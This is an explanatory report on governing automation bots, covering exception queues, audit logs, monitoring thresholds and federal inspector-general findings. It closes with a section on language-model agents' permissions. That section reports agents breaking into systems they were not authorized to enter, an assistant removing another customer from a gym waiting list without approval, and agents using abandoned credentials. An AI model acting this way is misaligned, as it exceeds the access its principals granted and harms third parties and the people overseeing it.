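Suppose the bot finds no purchase order for one of the 30 invoices and reports a business exception. In UiPath, someone assigns the failed item to a reviewer, who finds it on a page of review requests. The reviewer can see the invoice data, earlier attempts, colleagues' comments and a history of who did what. If the organization has turned on recording, there is also a video of up to the last three minutes of the failed run.

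Blue Prism's guide describes a simpler procedure. The business team gets its exceptions in a daily report, with separate alerts for urgent ones, and technical faults go to the team that runs the bots. A report suits clerks who have no login to the orchestrator, but its usefulness depends on the reasons it gives for each exception. The guide notes that developers often copy an error message from one step to another and forget to change it. A clerk who reads "Failed waiting for something" has to investigate the exception from the beginning.

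For the missing purchase order, the reviewer has a few choices:

- **Fix the cause and retry.** If the purchasing office creates the order, the reviewer can send the invoice back unchanged. UiPath creates a new item for the next attempt.
- **Enter the invoice by hand.** The reviewer should then mark the item as "Verified", which in UiPath prevents anyone from retrying it. It has no other effect, so the label doesn't prove that the invoice is in the accounts.
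- **Reject the invoice.** The reviewer returns it to the supplier, writes down why and closes the item in the same way.

Correcting an item's data is harder in some products than in others. Microsoft's *Manage work queues* describes how a person can put an item on hold, edit it and return it to the queue. According to VanamalaSrinivas, nobody can manually change an item's data in a Blue Prism queue, so a corrected invoice has to go in as a new item.

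Limits on automatic retries don't stop people from retrying items manually. UiPath leaves manual retries out of the count, and Blue Prism lets a person force another attempt after the maximum. ServiceNow's *Manage your work items in RPA Hub* describes how to send even a successful item back to the queue with its attempt count reset to zero. Resending an item is useful if the bot entered an invoice wrongly and somebody has deleted the entry. Otherwise it creates a duplicate, which is another reason for the bot to check the reference every time.

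Someone else should check the reviewer's decisions. At a minimum, whoever enters or corrects an invoice shouldn't also approve its payment. Someone else could also repeat some of the reviews. *Create or modify a queue policy*, a help page for general workflow software, describes a setting that sends a random percentage of items to another worker for a quality check. At 10%, the accounts office would recheck about three of its 31 cases a day, or about 60 in 20 working days. If the second worker disagreed with six of those decisions, the office would have a rough error rate for its reviewers, which it could not get from the queue alone.

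### How exception handling fails as oversight

If the accounts office can spare only two hours a day, it clears 20 of the 31 daily cases and the backlog grows by 11. After 20 working days, 220 invoices are waiting, about 22 hours of work. Some suppliers will be paid late, and the month-end books will omit debts the company owes. Blue Prism warns that bots may never reach low-priority items in a busy queue, and the same can happen when people choose which cases to review. The age of the oldest unresolved invoice is therefore a better warning sign than the number waiting.

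A reviewer with 220 cases has an incentive to approve them all without checking each one. ServiceNow lets a person select several items, type one comment and mark them all as complete, which sets their status to "Success". UiPath makes the reviewer set each item's status separately, which is slower but doesn't ensure that the reviewer thinks about each one. A manager could test reviewers by adding a few invoices with known errors, provided nobody can pay them.

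Managers can also shorten the queue by loosening the rules. Suppose the bot sets aside any invoice that differs from its purchase order by more than 1%. Raising the limit to 5% might remove half the exceptions, but it would also let a supplier add $500 to a $10,000 order without anyone looking at it. The process owner should approve this change, like any other change to a business rule. Blue Prism's guide recommends estimating in advance how often business exceptions will occur and investigating if there are more than expected. A sudden fall should also be investigated, because somebody may have weakened a check.

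The exception rate also depends on what a team counts. In Rubiano's *Exception handling from Robotics perspective*, a consultant asks other Blue Prism users whether a business exception should count as completed work, since the bot did everything its rules required. The argument has some merit, and Blue Prism's guide agrees that such cases are not errors. But the batch of 1,000 invoices could then have an exception rate of 5% before retries, 3.1% after them, or less than 0.1% if business exceptions count as completed. Anyone comparing two bots, or two vendors' claims, needs to know how each rate was calculated.

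The most serious failures raise no exception. In *REFramework System Exception Retries*, a thread on UiPath's forum, a developer describes a script that caught a technical error but didn't pass it on to the surrounding template, which then marked the item as successful. A developer in another thread, *REFramework*, found that the template detected technical failures automatically but registered a business exception only if the script checked for the problem and reported it.

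The supplier who moves the subtotal to where the total used to be is a case of this kind. UiPath can check that each item's data has the right format and fail those that don't, but a subtotal is a perfectly valid number. Unless the script compares the amount with the purchase order, the item ends the night as "Successful". (A language-model agent may likewise fail to recognize that a case is an exception.)

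Organizations therefore need to check some of the items the bot completes as well as those it fails to process. A small random sample by itself is likely to miss rare errors. If 1% of the completed invoices are wrong, a sample of 25 has only about a 22% chance of including one of them. A better check would include at least one invoice from each large supplier, since a changed layout affects all of that supplier's invoices, and would compare the ledger with suppliers' monthly statements.

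## Logs, monitoring and reconstructing what a bot did

When a sample check finds an invoice that the bot entered wrongly but marked as successful, someone has to work out what happened. The evidence is spread across several records that belong to different systems and often to different teams. Eulerich and colleagues want auditors to be able to retrace and reproduce everything an unattended bot does. Auditors can do this only if they can match those records to one another.

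### What each record shows

| Record | What it shows for the invoice bot | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's log of settings changes | Who uploaded a script, changed a schedule or edited a credential | Individual invoices |
| The bot's run log | When each step ran, on which machine and with which version of the script | Whether the accounting system accepted the entry |
| The queue's item history | The invoice data, the attempts and the result | What the bot did on screen |
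| The vault's access log | Which program or person fetched the password, and when | What they did with it |
| The accounting system's log | Which account created or changed an entry, and when | Which script or run was behind it |

The log of settings changes has some gaps. UiPath's *Audit* lists actions for creating, editing and deleting credential stores, but none for reading a password or approving a script. Blue Prism's *Audit Actions and Events* also covers changes to credentials but not their retrieval, so an investigator needs the vault's log to see who fetched one. When a user forces queue items to retry, Blue Prism's standard message includes the user and the queue but not the items.

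Run logs vary in detail. Blue Prism's *Operational Audit Overview*, written for an older version, describes a log of every button the bot presses, every piece of data it reads and every decision it makes. Even that is the script's side of the story. A message that the bot clicked "Save" doesn't prove that the accounting system saved anything. (A language-model agent may also record its reasoning, which is harder to treat as evidence.)

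### Tracing one wrong invoice

Suppose a supplier writes on March 20 that the company has paid only $10,000 of a $10,800 bill. With UiPath's software and good records, the investigation could go like this:

1. **The accounting entry.** The accounts office finds the invoice in the ledger. The account AccountsPayable.DW01 entered it at 2:14 a.m. on March 3, for $10,000.
2. **The account.** The identity record shows that this account belongs to the invoice bot, and names its sponsor and custodian.
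3. **The run.** The run log identifies the bot by its Windows account, which may have a different name from its accounting login. The platform administrator looks up the Windows account, searches around 2:14 a.m. and finds the run. A message with the invoice number confirms the match.
4. **The queue item.** The run log also gives a transaction ID, which leads to the item in the queue. The amount there is already $10,000, so the bot typed what it received. The mistake came from the script that reads the mailbox and fills the queue.
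5. **The script version.** The item's creation time leads to the mailbox script's own run, which used version 3.2.
6. **The input.** The supplier's original invoice is still in the mailbox. It has a new layout, with the $10,000 subtotal where the total used to be.
7. **The approval.** Orchestrator's audit log shows who uploaded version 3.2. The center of excellence's change records show that the head of accounts payable approved it in January, after tests on past invoices.

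If the vault's log shows that only Orchestrator fetched the bot's accounting password that night, a person is less likely to have signed in as the bot and typed the entry, although someone could have copied the password earlier.

The approver did nothing obviously wrong, because version 3.2 could read every layout the supplier had used by January. The center can now add a check against the purchase order, and the accounts office can review the supplier's other invoices since the redesign. Without the audit trail, the developer might have spent days looking for a fault in the script that types the entries.

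### Where the trail breaks

If the invoice bot shares its account with other bots, the second step no longer identifies a single bot, and the investigator has to rely more on times.

Matching log entries by time works only if the clocks agree. If a bot enters an invoice every 20 seconds, an investigator relying on a clock that is two minutes slow will be off by six invoices. Time zones cause larger errors. An entry made at 2:14 a.m. in New York in early March appears as 7:14 a.m. in a log that uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). On the night in autumn when the clocks go back, 1:30 a.m. happens twice. An organization can avoid most of these errors by setting every machine from the same time source and recording times in UTC.

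A shared reference is more reliable than a time for matching a bot's log messages to accounting entries. UiPath's *Log fields* explains how a developer can add custom fields to the run log. The script should add the invoice number when it starts an item and, after saving, the entry number that the accounting system assigned. A custom field stays on every later message until the script removes it, so a script that fails to do so could label the next invoice's messages with the previous invoice's number. If the script logs no reference, the investigator has to match supplier, amount and time, which is slow if the supplier sends ten bills for the same amount.

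Routine events can also make it harder to trace what a bot did. UiPath records the script's name and version only while the bot's machine is connected to Orchestrator. According to UiPath's *Managing logs in Orchestrator*, renaming a robot in an older version of the product hid the messages logged under its previous name.

### Completeness

Someone has to choose the log level, which determines how much the run log contains. The default is "Information", according to UiPath's *Logging and Log Levels*. An administrator can save space by recording only errors, but then the $10,000 invoice would leave almost no trace, because nothing failed. UiPath's *Logging Levels* also lists an "Off" setting, which records nothing.

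Comparing record counts from two systems can reveal missing or unexplained activity. If the queue lists 969 invoices as successful one night and the ledger contains 972 entries from the bot's account for the same night, the three extra entries need an explanation. They may be duplicates from retries, or somebody may have used the bot's password. The comparison is useful because few people should be able to alter both sets of records.

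A gap in the log can have an innocent cause. An older edition of UiPath's *About logs* says that if Orchestrator is unavailable, the bot's machine stores the messages and sends them later. The machine keeps its copy afterwards, so an investigator can compare it with the central log.

### Protection from administrators

An orchestrator's logs are supposed to record the actions of the people who run it, among others. If a Blue Prism administrator deletes run logs, the audit log records who did it, how many records they deleted and which dates those covered. An older page from Blue Prism says the product has no function for deleting the audit log itself, but somebody with direct access to the database could probably delete it. UiPath customers who run Orchestrator on their own servers have less protection, since UiPath's *About audit* says they can delete the audit logs manually.

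Developers can also influence the evidence because they write many of the messages in the run log. UiPath prevents a script's custom fields from overriding the run's ID, the script's version or the robot's name. It doesn't list the Windows account or machine name as protected, so an investigator should check both against another record.

The usual remedy is to copy the logs to storage that neither group can change. The Federal RPA Community of Practice recommends central storage that is protected from tampering. According to UiPath's *Exporting logs*, its cloud service can send run logs to a customer's own storage every hour, but not logs from before the customer set up the export. An administrator might also be able to turn the export off, so whoever looks after the storage should get an alert when an hourly file doesn't arrive.

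### Retention

The supplier in the example complained 17 days after the bot entered the invoice. If the letter had arrived in late April, much of the evidence could have been gone. UiPath's *About logs*, UiPath's *Orchestrator user guide* and its page on the audit log give these periods for the cloud service:

| Record | How long UiPath keeps it |
|---|---|
| Run log | At most 31 days |
| Completed queue items | 30 days by default, at most 180 |
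| Orchestrator's audit log | At least six months in searchable form, then as downloadable files until it is 24 months old |
| Sign-ins to the platform, including by bots | 90 days on screen, and two or five years by export, depending on the customer's plan |

After two months, an investigator who relied on the default settings could find out who had uploaded the script but not which invoices it had processed. To support an audit of the full year's accounts, a company therefore has to export the run log and archive the queue from the start. The Community of Practice advises agencies to keep documentation on key decisions readily accessible for at least a year before archiving it, and the logs of a bot that affects the accounts should be kept in a similar way.

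UiPath announced in *Orchestrator in Automation Cloud™* that its archives of completed runs would include the events but not the screenshots and recordings, which it would delete. An investigator who needs to see what was on the screen has to save them separately.

### Personal data and passwords in logs

Detailed logs help investigators but can also harm the people whose data the bot handles. UiPath's debugging messages include the arguments that each step used, so a carelessly written script could copy a supplier's bank details or even a password into the log. People who are allowed to read the log but not the supplier records would then see that information. Blue Prism can mask or omit sensitive data. For development environments, Blue Prism also advises customers to keep sensitive client information out of the database and to delete the run logs there every day.

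UiPath archives encrypted queue data in decrypted form, so the archive's storage needs access rules at least as strict as the queue's.

Leaving every value out of a log removes too much. In one of its data services, UiPath logs that someone changed a record but not the old or new values, so a reviewer could see that someone had edited a supplier's details but not whether the bank account had changed. For the invoice bot, a sensible compromise is to log the invoice number, the entry number and the amount. A reviewer who needs the bank details can look them up in the accounting system, which checks whether that person may see them.

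### Monitoring against a baseline

Monitoring is meant to shorten the time before somebody notices a problem and an investigation can start. The team records a bot's normal behavior, such as its hours, its volume and the systems it uses, and sets alerts for departures from it.

The Community of Practice recommends an operations plan that names the person responsible for running each bot, how often it runs and the expected batch size. The expected frequency and batch size can serve as a baseline until the bot has a run history. Eulerich and colleagues suggest an alert when a bot exceeds its allotted time by a set percentage. An unusually short run should also trigger an alert, because the bot may have skipped most of its work.

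It is fairly easy to monitor when a scripted bot runs and which systems it uses, because it should use the same few systems every night. If the invoice bot's account signs in at noon, or from an unfamiliar machine, someone should look into it. The explanation will sometimes be harmless, such as a rerun after a failure.

Volume is harder because it varies. Suppose the invoice bot handles 1,000 invoices on an average night, with a standard deviation of 50, so about two nights in three fall between 950 and 1,050. A fault then makes the mailbox script skip 120 invoices every night. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the nightly counts are independent and normally distributed.

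| Alert if the count differs from 1,000 by more than | False alarms in 250 normal nights | Chance of catching the fault on the first night | Average nights until an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 11 | 66% | 1.5 |
| 150 | Fewer than 1 | 27% | 3.6 |

The narrower limit is clearly better for this bot. The wider limit would prevent about 11 false alarms a year, saving five to six hours of work at half an hour per alarm. But it would also let the fault continue for about two more nights on average, leaving roughly 250 more invoices out of the accounts.

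The choice is less obvious for a team with 50 such bots. The narrower limit would produce about 570 false alarms a year, or more than two a night, and staff would probably start to dismiss them. The team could keep narrow limits for the bots that affect the accounts and use wider ones for the rest. Separate baselines for month-end and other busy periods would also remove some false alarms without making real faults harder to detect.

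A baseline for volume would not have caught the $10,000 invoice, because the bot entered the usual number of invoices at the usual time in the usual system. To catch that kind of error, the team has to monitor results, such as the share of each supplier's invoices that match their purchase orders.

The Community of Practice's guide introduces protected audit logs only at the third of its four maturity levels, for programs with more than 20 bots, and regular review of bots against set thresholds only at the fourth. According to the guide, small programs needn't spend much on maintenance because bots should seldom break. But a bot can enter wrong amounts without breaking, so even a program with a single payment bot has good reason to adopt both controls early.

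### Who reads the logs

A bot that logs 12 messages per invoice and handles 1,000 invoices a night produces 60,000 messages in a five-night week. Reading them at one per second would take almost 17 hours, so a weekly review has to focus on alerts, failed runs, changes to scripts and permissions, and differences between the queue and the ledger.

The reviewer needs access to all of these records, enough time, and some idea of what is normal, and few people have all three. The platform administrator can open every log in the orchestrator but may not know that a certain supplier never bills more than $5,000. The head of accounts payable would know this but may have no login to the orchestrator. An older version of Automation Anywhere's *Audit logs* describes role-based view-only access, which would let the accounts office read the log without being able to change the bots.

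The two could do most of the review together, but a third person should check the administrator's actions. Blue Prism says its audit subjects administrators to the same scrutiny as ordinary users, but this is true only if someone other than an administrator reads the log.

Managers also have to make sure the review happens. GSA's inspector general found that the agency hadn't done all the monitoring its own rules for bots required. A review is harder to skip if the reviewer has to trace one randomly chosen invoice each week from the ledger back to the approved script and save the result. This takes a few minutes if the records are in order. If the reviewer can't complete the trace, the team can fix the gap in the records while the run log still exists.

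## What government audits of bot programs found

Inspectors general are independent auditors inside US federal agencies who report to both Congress and the agency's head. They have examined bot programs at GSA, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Their reports are good evidence of how controls work in practice, because the auditors compared each agency's rules and claims with its records, and the agencies had to reply in public.

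The security audit at GSA covers the most controls. In December 2022, GSA had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones. It had also founded the Federal RPA Community of Practice, which advises other agencies on their bots. From October 2022 to March 2024, the auditors examined whether the bot program followed federal security rules and GSA's own, including the 2020 edition of its bot security guide.

### Monitoring that GSA required but didn't do

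The 2020 guide required baseline monitoring, which would alert managers if a bot accessed, read, wrote or moved more data than it was authorized to. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General, the program never developed this monitoring. The guide also told custodians to review their bots' activity logs every week, but they hadn't been given access to the logs. The guide required a yearly review of each bot's security controls and activities, after which GSA would decide whether to keep the bot in use. The program didn't complete those reviews either.

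The log rule had been in the guide for two and a half years when the audit began. A custodian who tried to follow it would have found the problem in the first week. Either the custodians didn't try, or they complained and nobody fixed it. Both would mean that no manager was checking whether the reviews took place.

### Security plans and retired bots

None of the 16 security plans that the auditors read covered bots as GSA's rules required, and seven didn't mention them.

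The auditors used their judgment to pick 20 of the 119 active bots, then read the plan for every system those bots used. Because the sample wasn't random, its results can't be projected to all 21 systems that interacted with bots. But even if the other five plans had been perfect, about three-quarters of the 21 would still have fallen short.

GSA was also slow to remove people's access after it retired a bot. Of the 56 custodians of its 24 retired bots, 55 kept their access for more than 14 days, the limit the auditors applied. Two custodians of a bot that handled Social Security numbers kept their access for over four months, and seven custodians of another bot with similar data kept theirs for almost ten months. Eight people still had access when the auditors checked, and GSA then promptly removed it.

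GSA had never removed the access of the 13 developers who worked on these bots. The systems involved held personal, financial and procurement data. The program's director explained that when the program began, nobody had considered how to retire a bot. GSA also had no record of removing access for three custodians, and some of its other records conflicted, partly because staff had requested removals through informal channels.

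GSA objected that its 14-day rule requires staff only to notify the account manager within that time. The auditors' description of the rule supports GSA, so the figure of 55 may overstate how often staff broke it. But four months is late on either reading. GSA also argued that it reduced the risk by disabling retired bots promptly. Disabling a bot should stop anyone from running it, but it doesn't remove a developer's access to the system the bot used.

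In June 2023, GSA introduced a process for removing custodians' access within 30 days. The auditors pointed out that the process didn't match the 14-day rule, didn't cover developers and wasn't in the bot guide.

### Changing the rules instead of the practice

GSA's managers told the auditors that many of the guide's requirements were unrealistic and should never have been included. They could have given the custodians access to the logs, but in February 2023, four months after the audit started, GSA issued a new edition without the baseline monitoring, weekly log reviews or annual reviews. The agency's chief information security officer approved it. GSA also made updating security plans optional, a change it later agreed to reverse.

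The managers had a reasonable argument. At 15 minutes per bot, weekly log reviews for 119 bots would take about 1,500 hours a year, and many reviews would turn up nothing. A rule that nobody follows can also mislead system owners into assuming that somebody is watching the bots, and deleting it at least makes the guide accurate.

But the managers could have kept the purpose of the reviews and reduced the work, for instance by reviewing only the bots that handle personal data or change financial records. The auditors mainly objected that GSA had changed its rules in reaction to their questions, without first assessing what the program needed. GSA replied that the updates ensured bots would operate securely from the start onward.

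A compliance audit compares what people do with what the rules require, so any organization can end a violation by deleting the rule, without making the bot any safer. An auditor who tested GSA in March 2023 against only the new guide would have had no reason to check for weekly reviews.

An organization can guard against this by treating the deletion of a control like a change to a bot. For any policy change, it could ask whether the change weakens or bypasses a security control, which is a question from GSA's test for system changes. Auditors should also compare the current rules with the previous edition and ask who approved each deletion and why.

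### Whether a bot could delete thousands of records

GSA agreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations but disputed a hypothetical example in the finding behind them, in which a bot deletes or overwrites thousands of records before anybody notices. GSA said its controls made such an error "technically impossible" and didn't let a bot delete or overwrite data unless somebody had specifically programmed it to.

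The auditors answered that the example was background, not a finding. They had based it on the Community of Practice's guide, which warns that a bot with faulty logic may process tens of thousands of transactions in a batch. They added that their finding showed room to strengthen the program's security. They didn't report testing GSA's claim, so the exchange doesn't settle whether it is correct.

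GSA's answer doesn't cover a bot that is meant to delete records but is badly programmed. For example, a script for removing duplicate invoices might treat any two invoices for the same amount as duplicates. The bot would then delete genuine invoices while following its script exactly.

GSA also claimed that it would notice in time, but it had never built the baseline monitoring that its guide required. It may have had other safeguards, such as limits inside the systems themselves, and the auditors describe no case in which a GSA bot wrongly destroyed records. A convincing test would be to have a bot try to delete several thousand dummy records and see what, if anything, stops it.

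### Recommendations that remain open

Four of the seven recommendations were still open on March 31, 2026, almost 20 months after the audit. According to GSA's *Semiannual Management Report to Congress*, the agency had moved their due date from July 2025 to August 31, 2026. The same four appear in GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026). They ask GSA to:

- reassess the whole bot guide, including whether its monitoring controls work
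- set up a way to enforce the guide
- check every relevant security plan for bots and their accounts
- check whether the security controls in those plans need updating

The three recommendations no longer on the list asked GSA to require updates to security plans, make sure that system owners consider updating their controls, and create a process for removing access. Most of this meant writing rules and procedures. The open recommendations mostly involve checking existing systems and enforcing the rules, which the program also failed to do the first time.

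### GSA's claim of 240,000 hours

Inspectors general have also checked how much work bots save. Managers use these estimates to decide which bots to build and keep, so if an estimate is too high, they may keep a useless bot running, and somebody has to protect its account.

GSA stated in its financial report for 2020 that more than 70 bots were freeing over 240,000 working hours a year. That is roughly 3,400 hours per bot, or the work of more than one and a half full-time employees. In November 2023, GSA's auditors reported that the agency hadn't checked the hours with the people who used the bots, and called the claim inaccurate and unreliable. GSA also hadn't tracked each bot's cost, so it couldn't tell whether any had paid for itself.

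HUD's inspector general had already cited GSA in February 2023 as an example of what an agency could achieve, with more than 100 bots and an estimated 430,000 hours saved annually. HUD's auditors took those figures from information supplied by the Community of Practice and noted that they hadn't tested them.

GSA has since improved how it measures savings. The auditors had recommended objective, auditable measures of the hours bots save and a record of each bot's development costs. GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) concluded in June that the agency had taken appropriate action and didn't need to do more. For this follow-up, the auditors spoke with managers, examined documents and did limited testing. The review is fair evidence that GSA now has a sound method, but it doesn't confirm the old claim or show how many hours the bots save today.

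### HUD's 14 bots

HUD reported that in March 2022 it had 14 bots in production that saved 13,644 hours a year. *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (HUD OIG, 2023) found seven bots in use and about 1,015 hours saved, or 7% of the hours HUD had reported.

The auditors got this result by asking the offices that were supposed to be using the bots. Two offices had abandoned theirs without ever using them in production. Three bots appeared mostly finished, but nobody had used them in production yet. HUD had also counted two bots separately, although each ran with another bot as part of a single process.

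A few bad estimates explain most of the difference in hours:

| Bots | Hours a year, according to HUD | Hours a year, according to the auditors | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that summarizes open financial obligations | 9,100 | 952, if anyone ever needs it | It took about three years to build, and staff had meanwhile done the work by hand |
| One that emails a survey to grant recipients | 2,100 | 24, once in use | HUD dropped part of the plan |
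| Three for internal billing | 1,500 | About 500 | The office's estimate of 500 hours covered all three, but HUD counted it for each |
| The other nine | 944 | 614, including 100 from a bot not yet in use | Offices had abandoned two of them |
| Total | 13,644 | About 2,090, of which 1,015 came from bots in use | |

The two bots at the top of the table account for 82% of HUD's claim, and neither was in use. HUD had used the offices' early estimates and never compared them with results. The auditors' figures are also estimates, since they came from the bots' users and HUD had no logs to check them against. But they are much more credible than HUD's figures, because the users knew whether they had a working bot.

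HUD paid a contractor at least $489,885 for a bot that would email staff who were late with their security training. The bot took more than 18 months to build, and HUD expected it to save 100 hours a year, but nobody had used it in production. Even if HUD had used it for five years, each hour saved would have cost about $980. Another bot, meant to send notices to grant recipients, cost at least $104,811, but the office that ordered it decided that the mail merge function it already used worked about as well.

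The actual costs were probably higher. HUD could supply figures for only one of the contractors that worked on the training bot, and it didn't track its own staff's time. Following the first requirement in the COSO paper, to check whether existing software can automate the process, might have prevented both projects. The auditors thought HUD's spreadsheet and email programs could also have sent the training reminders.

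HUD's managers mainly blamed a shortage of staff. HUD had assigned only two federal employees to the program, and both had other duties. HUD relied on contractors to build and repair its bots but let their contract lapse in March 2022. It then considered letting individual offices build their own bots with limited central oversight. This would have eased the shortage in the central team, but the offices would have had to find people with the same skills.

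### What HUD could not see

HUD had a central platform for its bots that had passed a security assessment. The platform could store every bot's logs in one place but wasn't doing so, and neither HUD's officials nor the contractor who ran the system knew that the logs were missing.

As a result, HUD couldn't look up how often a bot ran or failed. The chief information officer's staff didn't know that at least two bots weren't working, or that one office relied on a bot running in a development and testing environment. A monthly check that the previous night's logs existed would have revealed the missing records long before an auditor did.

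HUD's records of people's access were little better. One employee given access to test a bot still had it more than two years later, although HUD had abandoned the project. Another had kept unneeded access for almost a year. HUD's first list of users didn't show that five people could change data. During a demonstration for the auditors, one user opened an environment that, according to the list, they couldn't access.

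One attended bot at HUD searched a database under a machine's account rather than the account of the employee who ran it. The database's records therefore couldn't readily show who had made a search, and the employee might have seen data that their own account couldn't access. HUD said the bot predated the rule against this, but it hadn't corrected the bot by the time of the audit.

The auditors also read the files for five recent bot projects. None had a schedule or a budget, and two lacked a complete plan showing that the process owner had approved the release. One project had incomplete records of user testing. Another had an unsigned, unfinished privacy assessment, although the bot might have handled officials' names and addresses.

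HUD didn't dispute the finding and said it would work to carry out the four recommendations, which cover planning, logs, access reviews and credentials for attended bots. Federal Times asked how HUD would find the staff to support its bots, but the agency gave no details. HUD OIG lists all four recommendations as open.

### The bot that IRS staff could ignore

The first IRS bot gathers data from government websites to help staff decide whether a company is fit to receive a contract. The IRS expected it to save 11,250 hours a year. *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), put the first-year saving at 2,740 hours, worth about $328,800.

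The auditors compared the bot's usage records with a list of 2,774 new contracts. They could clearly match the bot to 1,096 of these, or 40%. They found no sign of use for 792, and the records for 826 were unclear. The other 60 had restricted company numbers. If staff had used the bot for all the unclear contracts, it would have covered 69% of the total, so the true saving may be much higher than the auditors' figure.

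Low use explains only part of the shortfall. The IRS assumed that each check by the bot saved two and a half hours, so its forecast required 4,500 checks a year. Even if staff had used the bot for all 2,774 contracts, they would have saved only about 6,900 hours. So the forecast was too high, unless the IRS had also counted checks on older contracts. The auditors used the same estimate of time saved per check, and they didn't test whether the bot was as accurate as a person.

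Procurement managers had made the bot optional because they wanted "grass roots acceptance" and feared that requiring it would hurt morale. This made some sense for a first project, and staff who still do a check by hand remember how it works. But the IRS had already offered its 224 contracting staff five training sessions, and they apparently still did many checks without the bot. In response to the audit, the IRS promised at least four more sessions. It might have learned more by asking trained staff why they preferred the manual check.

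The IRS also couldn't say what its bots cost. It had paid a contractor $376,450 for the procurement bot, more than the bot's estimated first-year saving. But the money came from a general technology budget and didn't appear among the bot program's expenses. In July 2020, the program still lacked an approved charter, an operating model and a suitable method for developing bots. The IRS agreed with the audit's four recommendations and said it would set up a separate cost code for each project.

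One control that worked was testing the bot for accurate results before the IRS released it. The auditors found that the tests covered key requirements and that staff had documented how they resolved any problems. The program did this without an approved development method, which suggests that a capable project team can make up for weak governance, at least while there is only one bot to manage.

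### Confirmed harm and exposure to risk

These audits confirm wasted money, missed savings and unreliable public figures, but contain less evidence of bots doing damage. A HUD employee reported that one bot in production gave inaccurate results, and said the office might go back to doing the work by hand. The auditors described no data theft, fraud or mass deletion through a bot at any of the agencies. Most of the security findings were that something could have gone wrong and the agency might not have noticed.

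The lack of reported damage is only mildly reassuring. HUD had no central logs, and GSA's custodians couldn't read theirs, so a small incident could have gone undetected. The auditors also focused mainly on compliance, security controls and savings, and didn't recheck large numbers of the bots' transactions.

There is less evidence from companies because they rarely publish their internal audits. At O2, a bot doing legitimate work set off a security alarm. At the company Kämäräinen studied, a change to one country's systems stopped another country's bot, and the failure was visible. Neither case provides much evidence about unnoticed errors in the accounts.

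The table separates confirmed results from exposure. In most rows, the agency had a written rule or principle that staff didn't consistently follow.

| Control | On paper | In practice | Consequence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline monitoring, GSA | Yes, until February 2023 | GSA never built it | Exposure: no alert if a bot handled more data than it should |
| Weekly log reviews, GSA | Yes, until February 2023 | Custodians had no access to the logs | Exposure: errors could continue unnoticed |
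| Annual bot reviews, GSA | Yes, until February 2023 | GSA didn't complete them | Exposure: bots stayed in use without a new check |
| Security plans that cover bots, GSA | Yes, then only a suggestion | None of 16 plans met the rule | Exposure: security assessors could overlook the bots |
| Removal of access to retired bots, GSA | A general access rule, but no process for bots | Late for 55 of 56 custodians, and never done for developers | Exposure: people kept unneeded access to sensitive data |
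| Measurement of savings, GSA | No adequate process | GSA didn't check hours with users | Confirmed: an unreliable public claim of 240,000 hours |
| Central logs, HUD | Policy called for log monitoring | The system didn't store the logs | Confirmed: HUD didn't know that at least two bots weren't working |
| Access reviews, HUD | A principle, but no procedure | At least two people kept access they didn't need | Exposure: possible misuse of that access |
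| User's own credentials for attended bots, HUD | Yes | One bot used a machine's account | Exposure: the database couldn't readily show who had searched it |
| Review of costs and value, HUD | Policy required estimates of value | HUD didn't track costs or results | Confirmed: at least $489,885 for a bot that nobody had used |
| Full cost of each bot, IRS | No allocation to each project | The IRS recorded only some direct costs | Confirmed: the IRS couldn't calculate the return on its bots |
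| Testing before release, IRS | No suitable method for bots | Staff tested the procurement bot anyway | None: the tests covered key requirements |

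## Identity and permissions for language-model agents

The inspectors general examined bots that followed scripts, so anyone who could read a script could find out what the bot would do with its access. Suppose a company replaces its invoice bot with a language-model agent that reads the same mailbox and signs in to the accounting system with the same account. The agent has tools for searching and changing records and a written instruction to enter every valid invoice, and a language model, rather than a script, determines each step.

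The agent should handle some cases that the bot could not. If a supplier moves the total to another part of the page, the agent can look for it there. If a supplier isn't on file, the bot would have reported a business exception, but the agent might create a new supplier record. Nobody approved that step in advance, so whether it succeeds depends on the account's permissions.

The access controls used for scripted bots still apply to language-model agents. Least privilege and segregation of duties need the most rework, because both relied partly on the script to limit what a bot did with its permissions.

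### Access that a script never used

A script uses only the permissions its steps call for, but an agent may use any permission it holds. Suppose an administrator once copied the invoice bot's rights from a clerk's account:

| Permission on the account | Does the script use it? | Could the agent use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Yes | Yes |
| Look up purchase orders | Yes | Yes |
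| Create invoice entries | Yes | Yes |
| Create suppliers | No | Yes |
| Change suppliers' bank details | No | Yes |
| Delete invoice entries | No | Yes |

A script can use only those of its account's permissions that its steps call for, while a language-model agent on the same account can use every permission the account has.

The three spare permissions were already a risk if somebody stole the password or changed the script, but the script itself never used them, so years without trouble don't prove that the account is safe. The company should remove the extra permissions before the agent's first run.

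Deciding what access an agent needs is harder than deciding what a script needs. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST's AI security initiative shows where agent governance breaks* argues that least privilege assumes somebody can define a purpose when granting access, and that this assumption fails for agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) list the same problem among their open questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

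The problem is smaller for the invoice agent than for a general assistant. The company knows the agent's purpose, even though it can't predict the agent's steps, and the first three permissions in the table are enough for that purpose. An assistant that staff can ask to do anything has no fixed purpose, so its permissions tend to grow until they cover every likely request.

An agent may also find access that nobody gave it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that even an agent with strict limits may exploit a vulnerability or pick up an abandoned credential. An agent looking for a missing purchase order might open a folder that contains an old script and its password, which a scripted bot would never do. Removing old passwords and retired bots' accounts is therefore more urgent once an organization uses agents.

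### What an agent can reach and what it may do

Permissions and network connections determine what an agent can reach, which is often much more than anyone has authorized it to use. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' systems, which the agents could reach but nobody had authorized them to enter.

AI assistants can also take actions their users haven't approved in everyday use. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) relayed a news report about an assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. Its user had asked for a booking but hadn't approved either action.

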